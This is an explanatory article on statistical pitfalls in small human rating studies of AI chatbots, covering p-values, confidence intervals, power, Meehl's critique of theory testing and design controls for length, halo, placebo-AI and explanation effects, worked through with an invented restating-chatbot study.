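# Statistical pitfalls in small human rating studies of AI systems: significance, hypothesised mechanisms and multiple testing

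## What a rating study measures and what a p-value says

In a rating study, people score the outputs of an AI system, or their experience with it, on fixed scales. Researchers run these studies because many of the qualities they want from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can't be checked against an answer key. A program can check a model's arithmetic, but to learn whether a reply to a worried person comes across as warm, researchers have to ask people, who usually answer with a number from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. The researchers average the numbers for two versions of the system and compare the averages with a significance test. If the p-value is small, they report a difference and often a reason for it.

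Reports of rating studies tend to overreach when they explain why ratings differ. A significance test compares numbers, and quite different causes can produce the same numbers. The test's error rate also applies to one test at a time, while a single questionnaire can easily involve a dozen tests. Small samples, several ratings from the same person and the coarseness of a 7-point scale cause further problems.

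### How researchers run a rating study

Researchers first choose the conditions to compare, such as two models or two ways of instructing one model. They then collect prompts (the messages the system replies to), generate responses and recruit raters. In one common design, the raters read finished texts. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) gathered 593 replies, some by humans and some by three language models, to posts from people looking for emotional support. It recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid participants. Each person rated four to eight replies for appropriateness and empathy on a 5-point scale, without knowing who had written them.

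In another design, the raters talk to the system themselves. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about difficult feelings, and read its suggestions. Before the suggestions, one group saw a few lines of "thinking" for five seconds that stressed emotional support, another saw lines that stressed expertise, and the third saw none. The chatbot's instructions for generating suggestions were the same for everyone, so a difference between the groups should come from the display.

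After the text or the chat, raters answer a page of questions. Many of these are Likert items, single questions with a short ordered range of answers, for example from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree". The raters in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* responded to six statements, including "The response was caring" and "Reading this response makes me feel validated". Strictly speaking, a Likert scale combines several such items into one score. Cox and colleagues used two items for warmth and one for respect. An outcome measure is anything on which researchers compare the conditions. Cox and colleagues had seven, and their three groups differed significantly on four, including warmth. The groups did not differ significantly on competence, respect or the wish to use the chatbot again.

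Most samples are small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 survey by Caine of user studies at venues such as CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The median study had 20 participants, and three quarters had 46 or fewer. Samples of expert raters are even smaller. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged medical answers by language models. The panels generally had five members or fewer.

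### An invented study

Take an invented example. A research team wants to know whether a chatbot should restate a person's problem before it gives advice. The team recruits sixty people and splits them at random into two groups of 30. Everybody reads the same message, in which a user describes a problem, and imagines having written it. One group then reads the reply of a chatbot that gives advice at once. The other group reads the reply of a chatbot that first restates the problem and then gives advice. Each person sees one reply and rates it on twelve 7-point items:

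- felt understood, empathy, warmth, respect, comfort
- helpfulness, competence, clarity, trust
- satisfaction, willingness to follow the advice, wish to use the chatbot again

The team also has a hypothesised mechanism, which is an explanation of why the ratings should differ. The team thinks that restating the problem makes users feel understood, and that feeling understood raises their ratings. This is a much stronger claim than the prediction that the ratings will differ.

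### One test from start to finish

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which is much simpler than a mechanism. Here the null hypothesis is that if everyone in the population from which the sixty people came rated one chatbot or the other, the two mean ratings would be equal. This is a statistical hypothesis, a statement about numbers, and it contains no claim about restating or feelings.

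In the sample, the people who read the restating chatbot rate "felt understood" 0.8 points higher on average. The standard deviation within each group, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the group's mean, is 1.4 points. Both numbers are ordinary for the field. In the study by Cox and colleagues, the 7-point measures had standard deviations of about 1.2 to 2.0, and the largest gap in warmth between two groups was 0.7 points.

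Two groups of 30 would almost never have identical means, even if the chatbots had identical effects. Some people rate everything highly, and by luck one group will get more of them. The standard error expresses how much the difference between the means would typically vary for this reason:

1.4 × √(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.361 points

Dividing the observed difference by its standard error gives the test statistic, t:

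t = 0.8 / 0.361 = 2.21

The team then looks up how often a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur if the null hypothesis were true. With 58 degrees of freedom (sixty people minus the two estimated means), it would occur 3.1 percent of the time, so p = 0.031.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a summary of the data at least as extreme as the one observed. In the calculation above, this model assumes that people were assigned to groups at random, that no rater influenced another, and that the team did not choose the test because its p-value was small. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes the p-value as a test of the null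 hypothesis and all these assumptions together. A small p-value suggests that at least one of them is wrong, but not necessarily the null hypothesis.

Alpha, or the significance level, is the threshold below which researchers call a p-value significant. They should choose it before they see any data, and most choose 0.05. The team's p-value of 0.031 is below 0.05, so the team may call its result significant. Alpha applies to the procedure across studies. If the null hypothesis is true and the other assumptions hold, a team that always uses 0.05 will get a false positive, a significant result where no difference exists, in 5 percent of its studies. The p-value, by contrast, is calculated from one study's data.

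The confidence interval is more useful than either. For a 95 percent interval, the team multiplies the standard error by 2.00, the value that t must reach for significance with 58 degrees of freedom, and goes that far to each side of the observed difference. The interval runs from 0.08 to 1.52 points. Greenland and colleagues describe such an interval as a summary of many tests. If the team had tested a true difference of 0.4 points instead of zero, it would have found p = 0.27 and not rejected it. The interval contains every true difference that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. A true difference of 1.6 points, just above the interval, gives p = 0.031, the same as zero does. The data are therefore as compatible with a restating effect twice as large as the observed one as they are with no effect.

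The 95 percent in a 95 percent confidence interval also describes the method. Across many valid studies, 95 percent of the intervals computed this way will contain the true value. This does not mean that a particular interval has a 95 percent chance of containing it.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. Here it is 0.8 points, or 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57 standard deviations. Points are easier to picture for readers who have the questionnaire, while standard deviations allow comparison with studies that used other scales.

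Power is the probability that a study gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Researchers calculate it before they recruit anyone, and a common target is 0.80. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* compared several versions of two language models and used that target for detecting weak agreement among raters about which version was best. The calculation gave about 37 participants for one model and 30 for the other, and the study recruited 50 for each. Power depends on the stated effect size, so a study with ample power for a large effect may have very little for a small one.

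### Two ways to misread the result

A p-value of 0.031 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3.1 percent chance of being true. Suppose the team had mistakenly shown all sixty people the same reply. The null hypothesis would then have a 100 percent chance of being true, yet about one such study in twenty would still yield a p-value below 0.05. To calculate the probability of the null hypothesis, the team would have to specify how plausible it was before the study, which a t-test does not take into account.

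People with statistical training often make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret such results. In an influential 1986 survey, Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists a significant t-test and six false statements about it. Two of the statements treated the test as giving the probability that a hypothesis is true. Three of the six were each believed by between 60 and 86 percent of the psychologists. When later researchers showed the same statements to methodology teachers, 80 percent got at least one wrong.

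The other misreading is to take a small p-value as evidence of a large effect. A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the precision of the measurement, which in turn depends on how many people took part. With 3,000 people in each group instead of 30, a difference of 0.08 points, which no user would notice, would also give a p-value of about 0.03. With 12 people in each group, the full 0.8-point difference would give a p-value of 0.18. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) similarly warns medical readers that a p-value below 0.05 does not show that a difference is real, clinically meaningful or large.

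This error is also common, though apparently less widespread. Among 418 Spanish academic psychologists in the review by Lytsy and colleagues, 35.2 percent agreed that a significant result implies an important effect. In another of the reviewed studies, students who had to guess effect sizes from only the label "significant" or "non-significant" associated the first with large effects and the second with negligible ones. A reader who sees only "p = 0.031" for the invented study is likely to assume a large effect too, and would not know that the interval extends down to 0.08.

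### How often AI papers report statistics

Many evaluations of AI systems do not report a p-value. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from the 2024 and 2025 computational linguistics conferences in which people judged long texts written by language models. Only 9 percent of the papers reported statistical metrics for those judgements, and none used a power analysis to choose its sample size. Among the papers that gave the numbers, the median was three raters and 170 rated samples. Almost a quarter of all the papers did not state how many raters they had. The coders gave credit for any information, however limited, so strict marking cannot explain the low figures.

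An earlier review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), also found a low rate. Of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing language models), 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 13.0 percent of the 445 papers used human ratings even in part, so the 16 percent mostly describes automatic scoring, and the 9 percent from Mei and colleagues is the better guide to rating studies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) repeats the 16 percent and calls statistics in AI evaluation "an afterthought, if it is a thought at all". It also says that researchers with fewer than 100 items to compare find virtually no guidance on which test or interval to use.

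Full reporting lets readers check the arithmetic. Cox and colleagues print a test statistic for every outcome. For overall perceived empathy, they give F = 3.48 (F is the equivalent of t when there are three groups) and p = 0.0033. With 2 and 230 degrees of freedom, that F corresponds to a p-value of about 0.032, which is about ten times larger. The result is still significant at 0.05, but the evidence is much weaker. Readers could not have found this error if the paper had printed only an asterisk.

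### What the result leaves open

Even if the invented team properly reports a difference of 0.8 points, an interval from 0.08 to 1.52, t = 2.21 and p = 0.031, a reader cannot tell why the ratings differ. For instance, the restating chatbot's reply is also longer, and the team could have obtained the same numbers if people gave higher marks to longer replies.

The reader also needs to know the results for the other eleven questions the team asked. If "felt understood" was the only one of the twelve measures with a p-value below 0.05, the result is weaker evidence than it would be if the team had asked only that question, because each additional test is another opportunity for a false positive.

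## Why a significant difference does not confirm the hypothesis behind it

The team in the invented study has to support four claims separately to get from a 0.8-point difference on "felt understood" to the mechanism it hypothesised.

| Claim | In the invented study | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The sample means differ | The 30 people who read the restating reply gave marks 0.8 points higher on average | Arithmetic |
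| The population means differ | People in general would rate the restating reply higher | The p-value of 0.031 |
| The change to the reply caused the difference | The same people would have given lower marks to the other reply | Random assignment |
| The proposed mechanism produced the difference | Restating made people feel understood, which raised their marks | Neither of these |

The same ratings would have given the same p-value even if the two groups had read different poems. If the test's other assumptions hold, a small p-value makes chance a poor explanation of the difference, but it doesn't help us choose among the other explanations.

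Random assignment supports the causal claim. If the team had let people choose their chatbot, patient readers might have preferred the one that restates, and they might also have given higher marks to everything. The p-value could still have been 0.031. Random assignment breaks any such link between the person and the reply, so the reply is the only systematic difference between the groups.

Trafimow (2024) points out in *Distinguishing Between Models and Hypotheses* that psychologists almost never draw their participants at random from a defined population. Experiments randomise only how the participants are split into groups, so the p-value, strictly, compares the split the team got with the other splits it could have got. Researchers must judge separately whether sixty paid volunteers resemble the chatbot's users.

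Even a perfect random split can't show whether the marks rose because of the restating or because of something that came with it, such as the extra length. The team has good evidence that something in the change raised the marks, but the hypothesis specifies which part.

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished the substantive theory, which is about minds and causes, from the statistical hypothesis that researchers derive from it. He complained that psychologists treat support for the statistical hypothesis as equally strong support for the theory. On seeing p < 0.001, they feel as if the theory had received support of about 0.999, although none of them would defend this inference if asked.

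Sometimes the gap is too small to matter. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, gives the example of a farmer who wants to know whether potash helps corn grow. If the plots with potash yield more than the plots without it, the only sensible conclusion is that the potash made the difference, which is all the farmer wanted to know. A company choosing between two finished chatbots can likewise stop at the causal claim. The invented team can't, because it wants to tell other developers why restating works.

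### Confirmed predictions and false theories

A significant result can fall well short of confirming the theory that predicted it, as a case from psychiatry shows. The researcher Sapolsky proposed that some patients unconsciously believe in conception through the mouth and birth through the anus. According to the theory, such patients should tend both to have eating disorders and to see frogs in Rorschach inkblots. Among 31 patients who saw frogs, 19 had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who did not see frogs, a highly significant difference.

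Lykken (1968), in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, asked 20 colleagues, most of them clinicians, how probable they found this theory. Their median answer was 0.01 both before and after they heard the result. They readily believed that noticing frogs is associated with eating disorders, but they could think of better explanations. Squeamish people, for instance, might both notice frogs and have problems with food.

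These clinicians avoided a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. A page won't load if the server is down, but a loose cable would also stop it from loading, so the failure to load doesn't prove that the server is down. It would be the same mistake to conclude that our mechanism is real because the restating reply got higher marks, as we would expect if the mechanism were real.

The opposite inference is valid. If a theory implies that marks will rise and they do not, the theory is false. In practice, though, no theory implies an observation by itself. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, spells out what else goes into a prediction: auxiliary theories, the condition that other things are equal, and the assumption that the researchers did what they think they did. The invented team relies on at least these assumptions:

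- The item "felt understood" measures that feeling, and people do not simply give high marks on every item to a reply they like.
- People who imagine having written a message react like people who really wrote it.
- The restatement was accurate, and the readers noticed it.
- Restating does not also set off something that lowers the marks, such as impatience at reading one's own problem again.
- The survey software showed each group the right reply.

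If the marks had not risen, the team would have known only that the mechanism or one of these assumptions was wrong. Meehl's example is a study in which researchers try to make students anxious by telling them they failed an exam. A good student may not believe it, or may get angry at the grader, and the anger may hide any effect of the anxiety.

Auxiliary assumptions also matter when a prediction succeeds. The item in the invented study has the same name as the feeling in the mechanism, but a higher rating on it is direct evidence for half of the theory only if the item measures that feeling. The other half, that the feeling raises the remaining ratings, would need separate evidence.

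### Why a prediction of direction is a weak test

All successful predictions have the logical form of the frog study, including those of physics, and some of them are still impressive. Meehl's argument explains why a significant difference between two groups usually isn't. It has four premises:

1. The theory predicts only a direction, for instance that one group will score higher than the other.
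2. In the population, the difference is almost never exactly zero.
3. A precise enough study will detect any difference that is not exactly zero.
4. A theory with no truth in it will still pick the right direction about half of the time.

It follows that in a precise enough study, a worthless theory has about an even chance of a significant result in its favour.

Meehl argues that differences are almost never zero because anything psychologists measure depends on many causes. Two groups could be exactly equal only if they matched on every cause or if all the mismatches cancelled out. The 1990 article supports this with a questionnaire completed by 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors. Meehl and Lykken tested all 990 pairs of 45 variables, such as birth order, religion and hobbies, and found that 92 percent were significantly related. For example, 67 percent of the members of one Lutheran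 synod sang or played an instrument, compared with 58 percent in another. Meehl called this background of real but theoretically uninteresting relationships the crud factor.

Such differences are more likely to reach significance in a more precise study. Suppose the true difference between the two chatbots is 0.1 points. With 30 people in each group, about 5 percent of studies would find a significant difference in the right direction. With 3,000 in each group, 79 percent would, and with 10,000, almost all would.

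To explain why the chance is even, Meehl imagines two urns, one containing theories and the other possible experiments. Someone draws one item from each and pretends that the theory predicts a higher score in the experimental group. Chance also decides which group is called experimental, so this prediction will be right half the time.

Meehl found this paradoxical because better methods make the test easier to pass in psychology but harder in physics. A physical theory usually predicts a number, and a wrong theory is less likely to match that number as measurements become more precise. The statistician Andrew Gelman says in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) that he had read the 1967 article many times without noticing this point. He gives the example of astronomers, who test the model they believe in. They gathered data until circular orbits failed, and then gathered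 more. Psychologists usually test a hypothesis of no difference that nobody believed, so rejecting it does not count against their own theory.

Real studies are far from perfectly precise, but a false theory's predictions can still often succeed in them. Lykken guessed that unrelated psychological variables correlate at about 0.20 on average. With 100 participants, a false theory would then succeed about one time in four. Meehl assumed a correlation of 0.30 and two groups of 37, a typical size in the journals at the time, and got about one in three. Researchers who see a significant result tend to think a false theory's chance of success is one in twenty.

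The even chance also limits how much a pass can support a theory. Even if a true theory is certain to pass, a false one passes half of the time, so a pass at most doubles the odds that the theory is true. A probability of 0.01 would rise to only about 0.02, so it was not unreasonable for Lykken's colleagues to stay at 0.01.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' theorem uses the probability of a hypothesis before a result, the chance of that result if the hypothesis is true and the chance if it is false to calculate the probability of the hypothesis after the result. Suppose the invented team gives its mechanism a probability of 0.30 before the study. If the mechanism is real, the chance of a significant result is 0.60, which is roughly the study's power for a true difference of 0.8 points.

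Much depends on the chance of a significant result when the hypothesised mechanism is absent. If nothing else could raise the ratings, any such result would be a false positive, with a chance of 0.05. If reply length or some other feature could also raise them, the chance is higher. For example, suppose a rival cause is at work in half of these cases and gives a 0.55 chance of significance there, while the other half produce only false positives. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.30.

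Imagine 1,000 studies like this one, of which 300 test a real mechanism.

| Chance of significance without the mechanism | Significant, mechanism real | Significant, mechanism not real | Probability of the mechanism after a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 180 | 35 | 180 / 215 = 0.84 |
| 0.30 | 180 | 210 | 180 / 390 = 0.46 |

The p-value is 0.031 in both rows. In the upper row, which considers only chance as an alternative, a significant result is 12 times as likely with the mechanism as without it, so a reader will be fairly confident in the mechanism. In the lower row, which takes rival causes seriously, a significant result is only twice as likely with the mechanism as without it, so a reader should still think the mechanism slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

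A larger sample will not help the second reader. If the team recruits so many people that any real cause is certain to give a significant result, the probability of the mechanism after such a result rises from 0.84 to 0.90 when there are no rival explanations. With rivals, the chance of significance without the mechanism goes up to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the probability of the mechanism falls from 0.46 to 0.45. This is a small-scale example of Meehl's paradox, since the extra participants help to rule out chance when it is no longer the main alternative to the mechanism.

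A non-significant result would have lowered the probability of the hypothesis from 0.30 to 0.15 without rival explanations, and to 0.20 with them. The study provides some evidence either way, but where rival explanations are plausible, it changes a reasonable opinion much less than the words "significant" and "non-significant" suggest.

### Replies to Meehl and Lykken

Defenders of significance tests have argued that Meehl blames the test for failing at a job it was never meant to do. Chow (1988), in *Significance Test or Effect Size?*, describes testing a theory as an argument with several steps. The theory implies that marks will rise in one condition, and the significance test only has to settle, yes or no, whether they rose. Chow agrees that this decision alone cannot establish anything about the theory. In a later reply to critics, *Author's Response*, Chow writes that the test excludes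 chance, while the design of the experiment excludes the recognised alternative explanations. If some alternatives remain, researchers should derive other predictions from the theory and test them in further experiments until no rival can account for all the results.

Chow and Meehl largely agree on the logic of a single test but disagree about practice. Chow's defence depends on the researcher actually running the controlled experiment and the follow-ups, so it does not justify attributing a significant difference to the hypothesised mechanism when a paper reports only that difference.

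Chow also answers the complaint that the null hypothesis is always false, arguing that a significance test only involves working out what would happen if it were true, and that people can reason correctly from a false assumption. That is right, and the p-value is valid whether or not the null hypothesis is true. But Meehl objected that rejecting a hypothesis that is almost certainly false achieves little, and Chow's reply doesn't address this objection.

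Keuth (1973) disputed Meehl's figure of one half in *On Prior Probabilities of Rejecting Statistical Hypotheses*. Keuth argued that the probability of a significant result before a study depends on the probabilities of the various hypotheses, which nobody knows. Keuth therefore accepted judgements that something is more or less probable, but not numerical probabilities. Swoyer and Monson published a rebuttal in 1975, and Meehl's own articles also contain an answer. Meehl had already pointed out in 1967 that the one half comes from labelling the groups at random and needs no assumption about how large the true differences are. In 1990, Meehl added that if "all theories and all experiments" is too vague a class for probabilities, then so is the endless series of studies to which the 0.05 of a significance test refers.

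Meehl's answer holds for the urns, but researchers don't draw their theories from urns, and nobody can say whether a false mechanism in a particular rating study has a chance of 0.50, 0.30 or 0.10. Keuth's objection is a good reason to treat the 0.30 in the calculation above as a judgement that readers may replace with their own. The conclusion that rivals weaken the evidence does not depend on the exact figure.

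Some directional predictions also test a theory much better than a coin toss would. Trafimow discusses an example that Maxwell and colleagues used in 2008 to defend significance tests. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to evaluate a study favourably. Common sense suggests that higher pay should produce better evaluations. Festinger and Carlsmith's theory of cognitive dissonance predicted the reverse, and the low-paid group did give the better evaluations. The significant difference counted heavily against the common-sense explanation, but it did not single out cognitive dissonance. The psychologist Daryl Bem later argued that low pay may have set off a different process, self-perception.

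Trafimow goes further and rejects significance tests altogether, because every test relies on at least one false assumption, which might explain a small p-value. This seems too strong. A slightly skewed distribution of ratings will not produce a difference of 0.8 points in a randomised study, and researchers can check how much such flaws matter. Bem's objection is more serious because it holds even if every statistical assumption is exactly true.

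### How much applies to a randomised rating study

In 1967, Meehl thought that the argument also applied to experiments, though with smaller differences, because almost anything researchers do to people slightly affects their attention or arousal. Meehl was confident, for example, that a large enough sample would show a difference between hungry and well-fed people in how well they name colours. In the 1990 article, however, Meehl restricted the argument to correlational data, which researchers collect without manipulating anything. According to a footnote, Lykken and several graduate students considered this restriction too conservative.

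Later experiments support the restriction. If every manipulation had some noticeable effect on everything, experiments with thousands of participants would nearly always find significant differences. Daniel Lakens's textbook chapter *Asking Statistical Questions* lists several large randomised replications that did not. In one, 1,894 people rated how funny something was while using the muscles for either smiling or pouting. The ratings differed by 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.16. In another, with 4,493 participants, thinking about professors or hooligans made no significant difference to their general knowledge. A few did find tiny effects. In one of these, reading more hostile words raised ratings of a character's hostility by 0.08 points, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.16.

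These intervals don't prove that any effect is exactly zero, but an effect that is hard to detect with 2,000 people will rarely mislead a team that studies sixty. The claim that the null hypothesis is never exactly true therefore matters very little in a small randomised study.

In a typical chatbot study, people rate the text that the researchers changed, so any visible change can affect the ratings. In the smiling experiment, by contrast, both groups rated the same thing. *Asking Statistical Questions* notes that people in an experimental condition may read more words, think harder or process more novel information, and that each of these can shift the result for reasons unrelated to the theory. The restating reply plausibly makes people do all three.

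Such side effects can be as large as the effect the team is looking for, so they can produce significant results even with 30 people in a group. They may also go in the direction the team predicted more than half of the time, because researchers usually add something they expect people to like, and people may like it for several reasons. Meehl similarly observed in 1990 that even a researcher with a worthless theory has common sense, and will therefore guess the direction correctly more often than chance.

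Meehl's argument about rival explanations therefore applies in full here, though his argument about very large samples hardly does. How much rival explanations weaken a given study depends on how the replies being compared differ. If two replies are alike in everything except the restating, the chance of significance without the mechanism falls towards 0.05. If they differ in five ways, the chance may be higher than 0.30. Careful design, which Chow recommends, lowers this chance.

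### Riskier predictions

The other remedy is to predict something that would be surprising if the mechanism were false. Meehl illustrated this in 1978 with an imaginary theory of the weather and a series of predictions, each ruling out more possible outcomes than the last. If the theory correctly predicts rain at some time in April, nobody will be impressed. If it correctly predicts rain on exactly 7 days, people may call it luck. If it correctly names the 7 days, they will start to pay attention, and if it also gives the right inches of rain for each day, they will conclude that there must be something to it.

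An ordinary two-sided test is a weak test of a theory. As Lakens notes in his chapter, only a true difference of exactly zero would count against the theory. In a one-sided test, any true difference of zero or less would count against it, which is about half of the possibilities. A prediction that the difference will lie within a narrow range rules out nearly all of them.

The invented team could predict the size of the difference, for example between 0.5 and 1.1 points, and require the whole 95 percent interval to lie in that range. Its actual interval, from 0.08 to 1.52, would fail this test. Even if the observed difference fell in the middle of the range, the team would need about 170 people in each group to pass. With a predicted range, more data make the test harder for a wrong theory to pass, as in physics.

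Hardly any theory about users' feelings predicts a specific difference, such as 0.5 points on a 7-point item, and Gelman doubts that psychologists should even try to build models like those of physics. A rough estimate can still be useful. Lykken made assumptions generous to the frog theory and calculated that about 33 percent of the patients who saw frogs should have eating disorders. The observed figure was 61 percent. The larger effect was a problem for the theory because it suggested that something else was producing most of the effect.

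Where a theory gives no numbers, Meehl suggested predicting an order or the shape of a curve. The team could compare three replies that restate none, half or all of the problem and predict that the marks will rise in that order. If all orders were equally likely, this prediction would be right by chance one time in six. But a prediction is risky only if plausible rival explanations do not make it too, and here a preference for long replies would produce the same order, because the replies get longer as they restate more of the problem.

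Lykken recommended testing several separate predictions from one theory. If each has an even chance of coming true by luck, the chance that all of them do halves with each added prediction. This holds only if the predictions are independent, and Lykken warned that tests on the same sample at the same time seldom are. If all twelve ratings in the invented study went up, that would be far weaker evidence than twelve independent confirmations, because people who like a reply may rate it higher on every item.

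To test the mechanism, a third group could read a reply of the same length that restates the problem but gets an important detail wrong. Most of the advantage should disappear if people give higher marks because they feel understood, but remain if they simply like longer replies. The test isn't perfect, since a mistake may also annoy people for other reasons. Suppose the probability of finding an advantage for the accurate restatement and none for the inaccurate one is 0.50 if the mechanism is real and 0.10 if it is not. If that pattern appears, the probability that the mechanism is real rises from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.46 after the simple comparison.

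To claim that an effect has vanished, the team needs an interval for the difference that is narrow enough to exclude any advantage worth caring about. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small group can easily produce one by chance. The team should also create the condition itself and assign people to it at random. If it instead predicts that restating helps only people who score high on a loneliness questionnaire, it will be comparing groups that differ in many other ways. Meehl classed experiments that depend on such a comparison as correlational, and the crud factor applies to them in full.

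## Other explanations for higher ratings, and designs that separate them

Researchers can weaken a rival explanation by adding a group or question for which it and the hypothesised mechanism predict different ratings. Four rival explanations are so common in studies of AI systems that a team should plan for them before recruiting participants.

### Longer and more fluent text

People put more trust in longer text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one experiment, with 179 participants, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This finding is about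 readers rather than the models used, such as GPT-3.5, which are long out of date.

These participants were estimating something with a right answer, since the models answered between 50 and 63 percent of the questions correctly. A rater who scores "felt understood" has no such answer to estimate, so length could easily affect that score too.

Fluency can have a similar effect. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) summarises psychological research in which people judged statements to be truer when they were easier to take in. Language models write very fluently, so raters may judge their answers to be more accurate or useful than they are. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the threats to a trial's validity, because an AI tool can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity"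 without improving the ability that the scores should measure.

The usual control is to match the responses for length, but this can introduce another difference. If the invented team cuts advice from the restating reply until both replies have the same number of words, the restating group gets less advice. It is better to leave the advice unchanged and add something else to the shorter reply. To control for fluency, the team can have one editor or language model put all the replies into the same style.

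### A halo from overall liking

A halo effect occurs when someone's overall impression of a thing affects their ratings of its separate qualities. For example, a doctor who likes a well-written answer may rate its facts too highly. Elangovan and colleagues found that 9 of the 19 papers they examined from leading medical journals used Likert ratings to judge whether a model's text was factually correct and complete. They recommend splitting the answer into single facts and having people check each one.

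Feelings can't be checked this way, and the halo effect is a serious alternative explanation in the invented study. If people simply like the restating reply better, they may give it higher scores on all twelve ratings, including "felt understood", which the proposed mechanism would also raise.

To tell the two explanations apart, the team could add an item that liking could raise but feeling understood should not, such as whether the reply was free of spelling mistakes. If neither reply contains a mistake but the restating reply still gets higher marks for spelling, the ratings show a halo effect. The team could also give each item to different people, so that nobody's answer to one item could influence their answer to another. General liking could still influence each person's single answer.

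A halo effect doesn't necessarily influence every rating item. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts' overall scores for research ideas correlated at 0.85 with their excitement scores but at only 0.10 with their feasibility scores.

How much people like a system affects their behaviour less than it affects their ratings. Elangovan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu, although they were much faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. A team that wants to know whether a chatbot's advice is useful should record what people do with the advice as well as how they rate it.

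### The belief that an AI is involved

Medical researchers give a control group an inert pill because people who expect to get better often report that they have. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested a sham AI system in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. They analysed data from 64 participants, who saw a letter for 50 milliseconds and had to say which of two letters it was. For half of the 400 trials, participants read on the screen that an AI system was adapting the pace of the task to their stress, supposedly measured by electrodes on their fingers. For the other half, they read that the system was inactive. There was no AI, and the pace was always random.

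Participants estimated their scores before and after the task, averaging 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI "active" and 130 with it "inactive". Their real accuracy was 90.1 and 89.4 percent, a difference of one or two correct answers in 200. They also responded 7 milliseconds faster with the AI "active". If the researchers had relied only on the estimates, they would have credited a nonexistent system with about 12 extra correct answers. Real performance also improved slightly, so expectations can affect objective measures too.

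Warnings did little to lower these expectations. The half of participants who had read that the system worsened performance and increased stress were about as optimistic as those who had read the opposite. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description and predicted their scores. Those who could continue without understanding it expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who first had to answer questions about the description correctly expected only 3 more, though they still thought they would be faster with the AI.

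The label can also lower ratings. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Ragot and colleagues in which people rated AI-generated art less favourably when it was labelled as made by an AI than when it was labelled as made by a human.

To measure what an AI system contributes, researchers need a sham condition, in which people believe they are using the system but are not. When comparing texts by humans and models, they should blind the raters to the source. In the invented study, everyone knows that a chatbot wrote the reply, so this belief cannot explain a difference between the groups. If the team compared the chatbot with a human counsellor, beliefs about who wrote the reply would be a serious alternative explanation.

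Blinding can fail even if nobody tells raters where a text came from, because its style may reveal the source. Researchers should therefore ask raters at the end to guess the source, and report how often they were right.

### Explanations without content

A chatbot's recommendation may seem more trustworthy because a reason follows it, regardless of its content. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) compared responses with real justifications, fake justifications and none. When people ranked the responses side by side, they trusted those with a justification more, even if it was fake. The advantage disappeared when they rated responses on a Likert item, where the average was close to 4 out of 5 with or without a justification.

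Other experiments also disagree about how much explanations matter. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more confident and more likely to adopt a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation answered correctly only 17.2 percent of the time, less often than people who saw none. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence on a 7-point scale was 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation and 5.78 with none (p = 0.652). This null result is somewhat informative because the same ratings were significantly higher when the AI system was more certain of its advice.

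The control here is a placebo explanation, which looks like a reason but contains nothing relevant. If people respond to the content, they should rate a real explanation higher than the placebo. People who compare two responses notice when one lacks a reason, but people who see only one response may not notice that a reason is missing. The invented team shows each person only one reply, so the mere presence of a reason is less likely to affect its results than those of a team that asks people to choose between two.

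### Manipulation checks

All these controls depend on participants noticing what the researchers changed and believing what they were told. A manipulation check tests whether they did. At the end of their experiment, Kloft and colleagues revealed the deception and asked the 64 participants whether they had believed in the AI. 27 had fully believed in it, 27 had had some suspicions and 10 had not believed in it. These answers are weak evidence that the sham failed for the 37 who reported doubt or disbelief, because people may claim afterwards to have seen through a trick, and the gain in speed did not depend on their answers.

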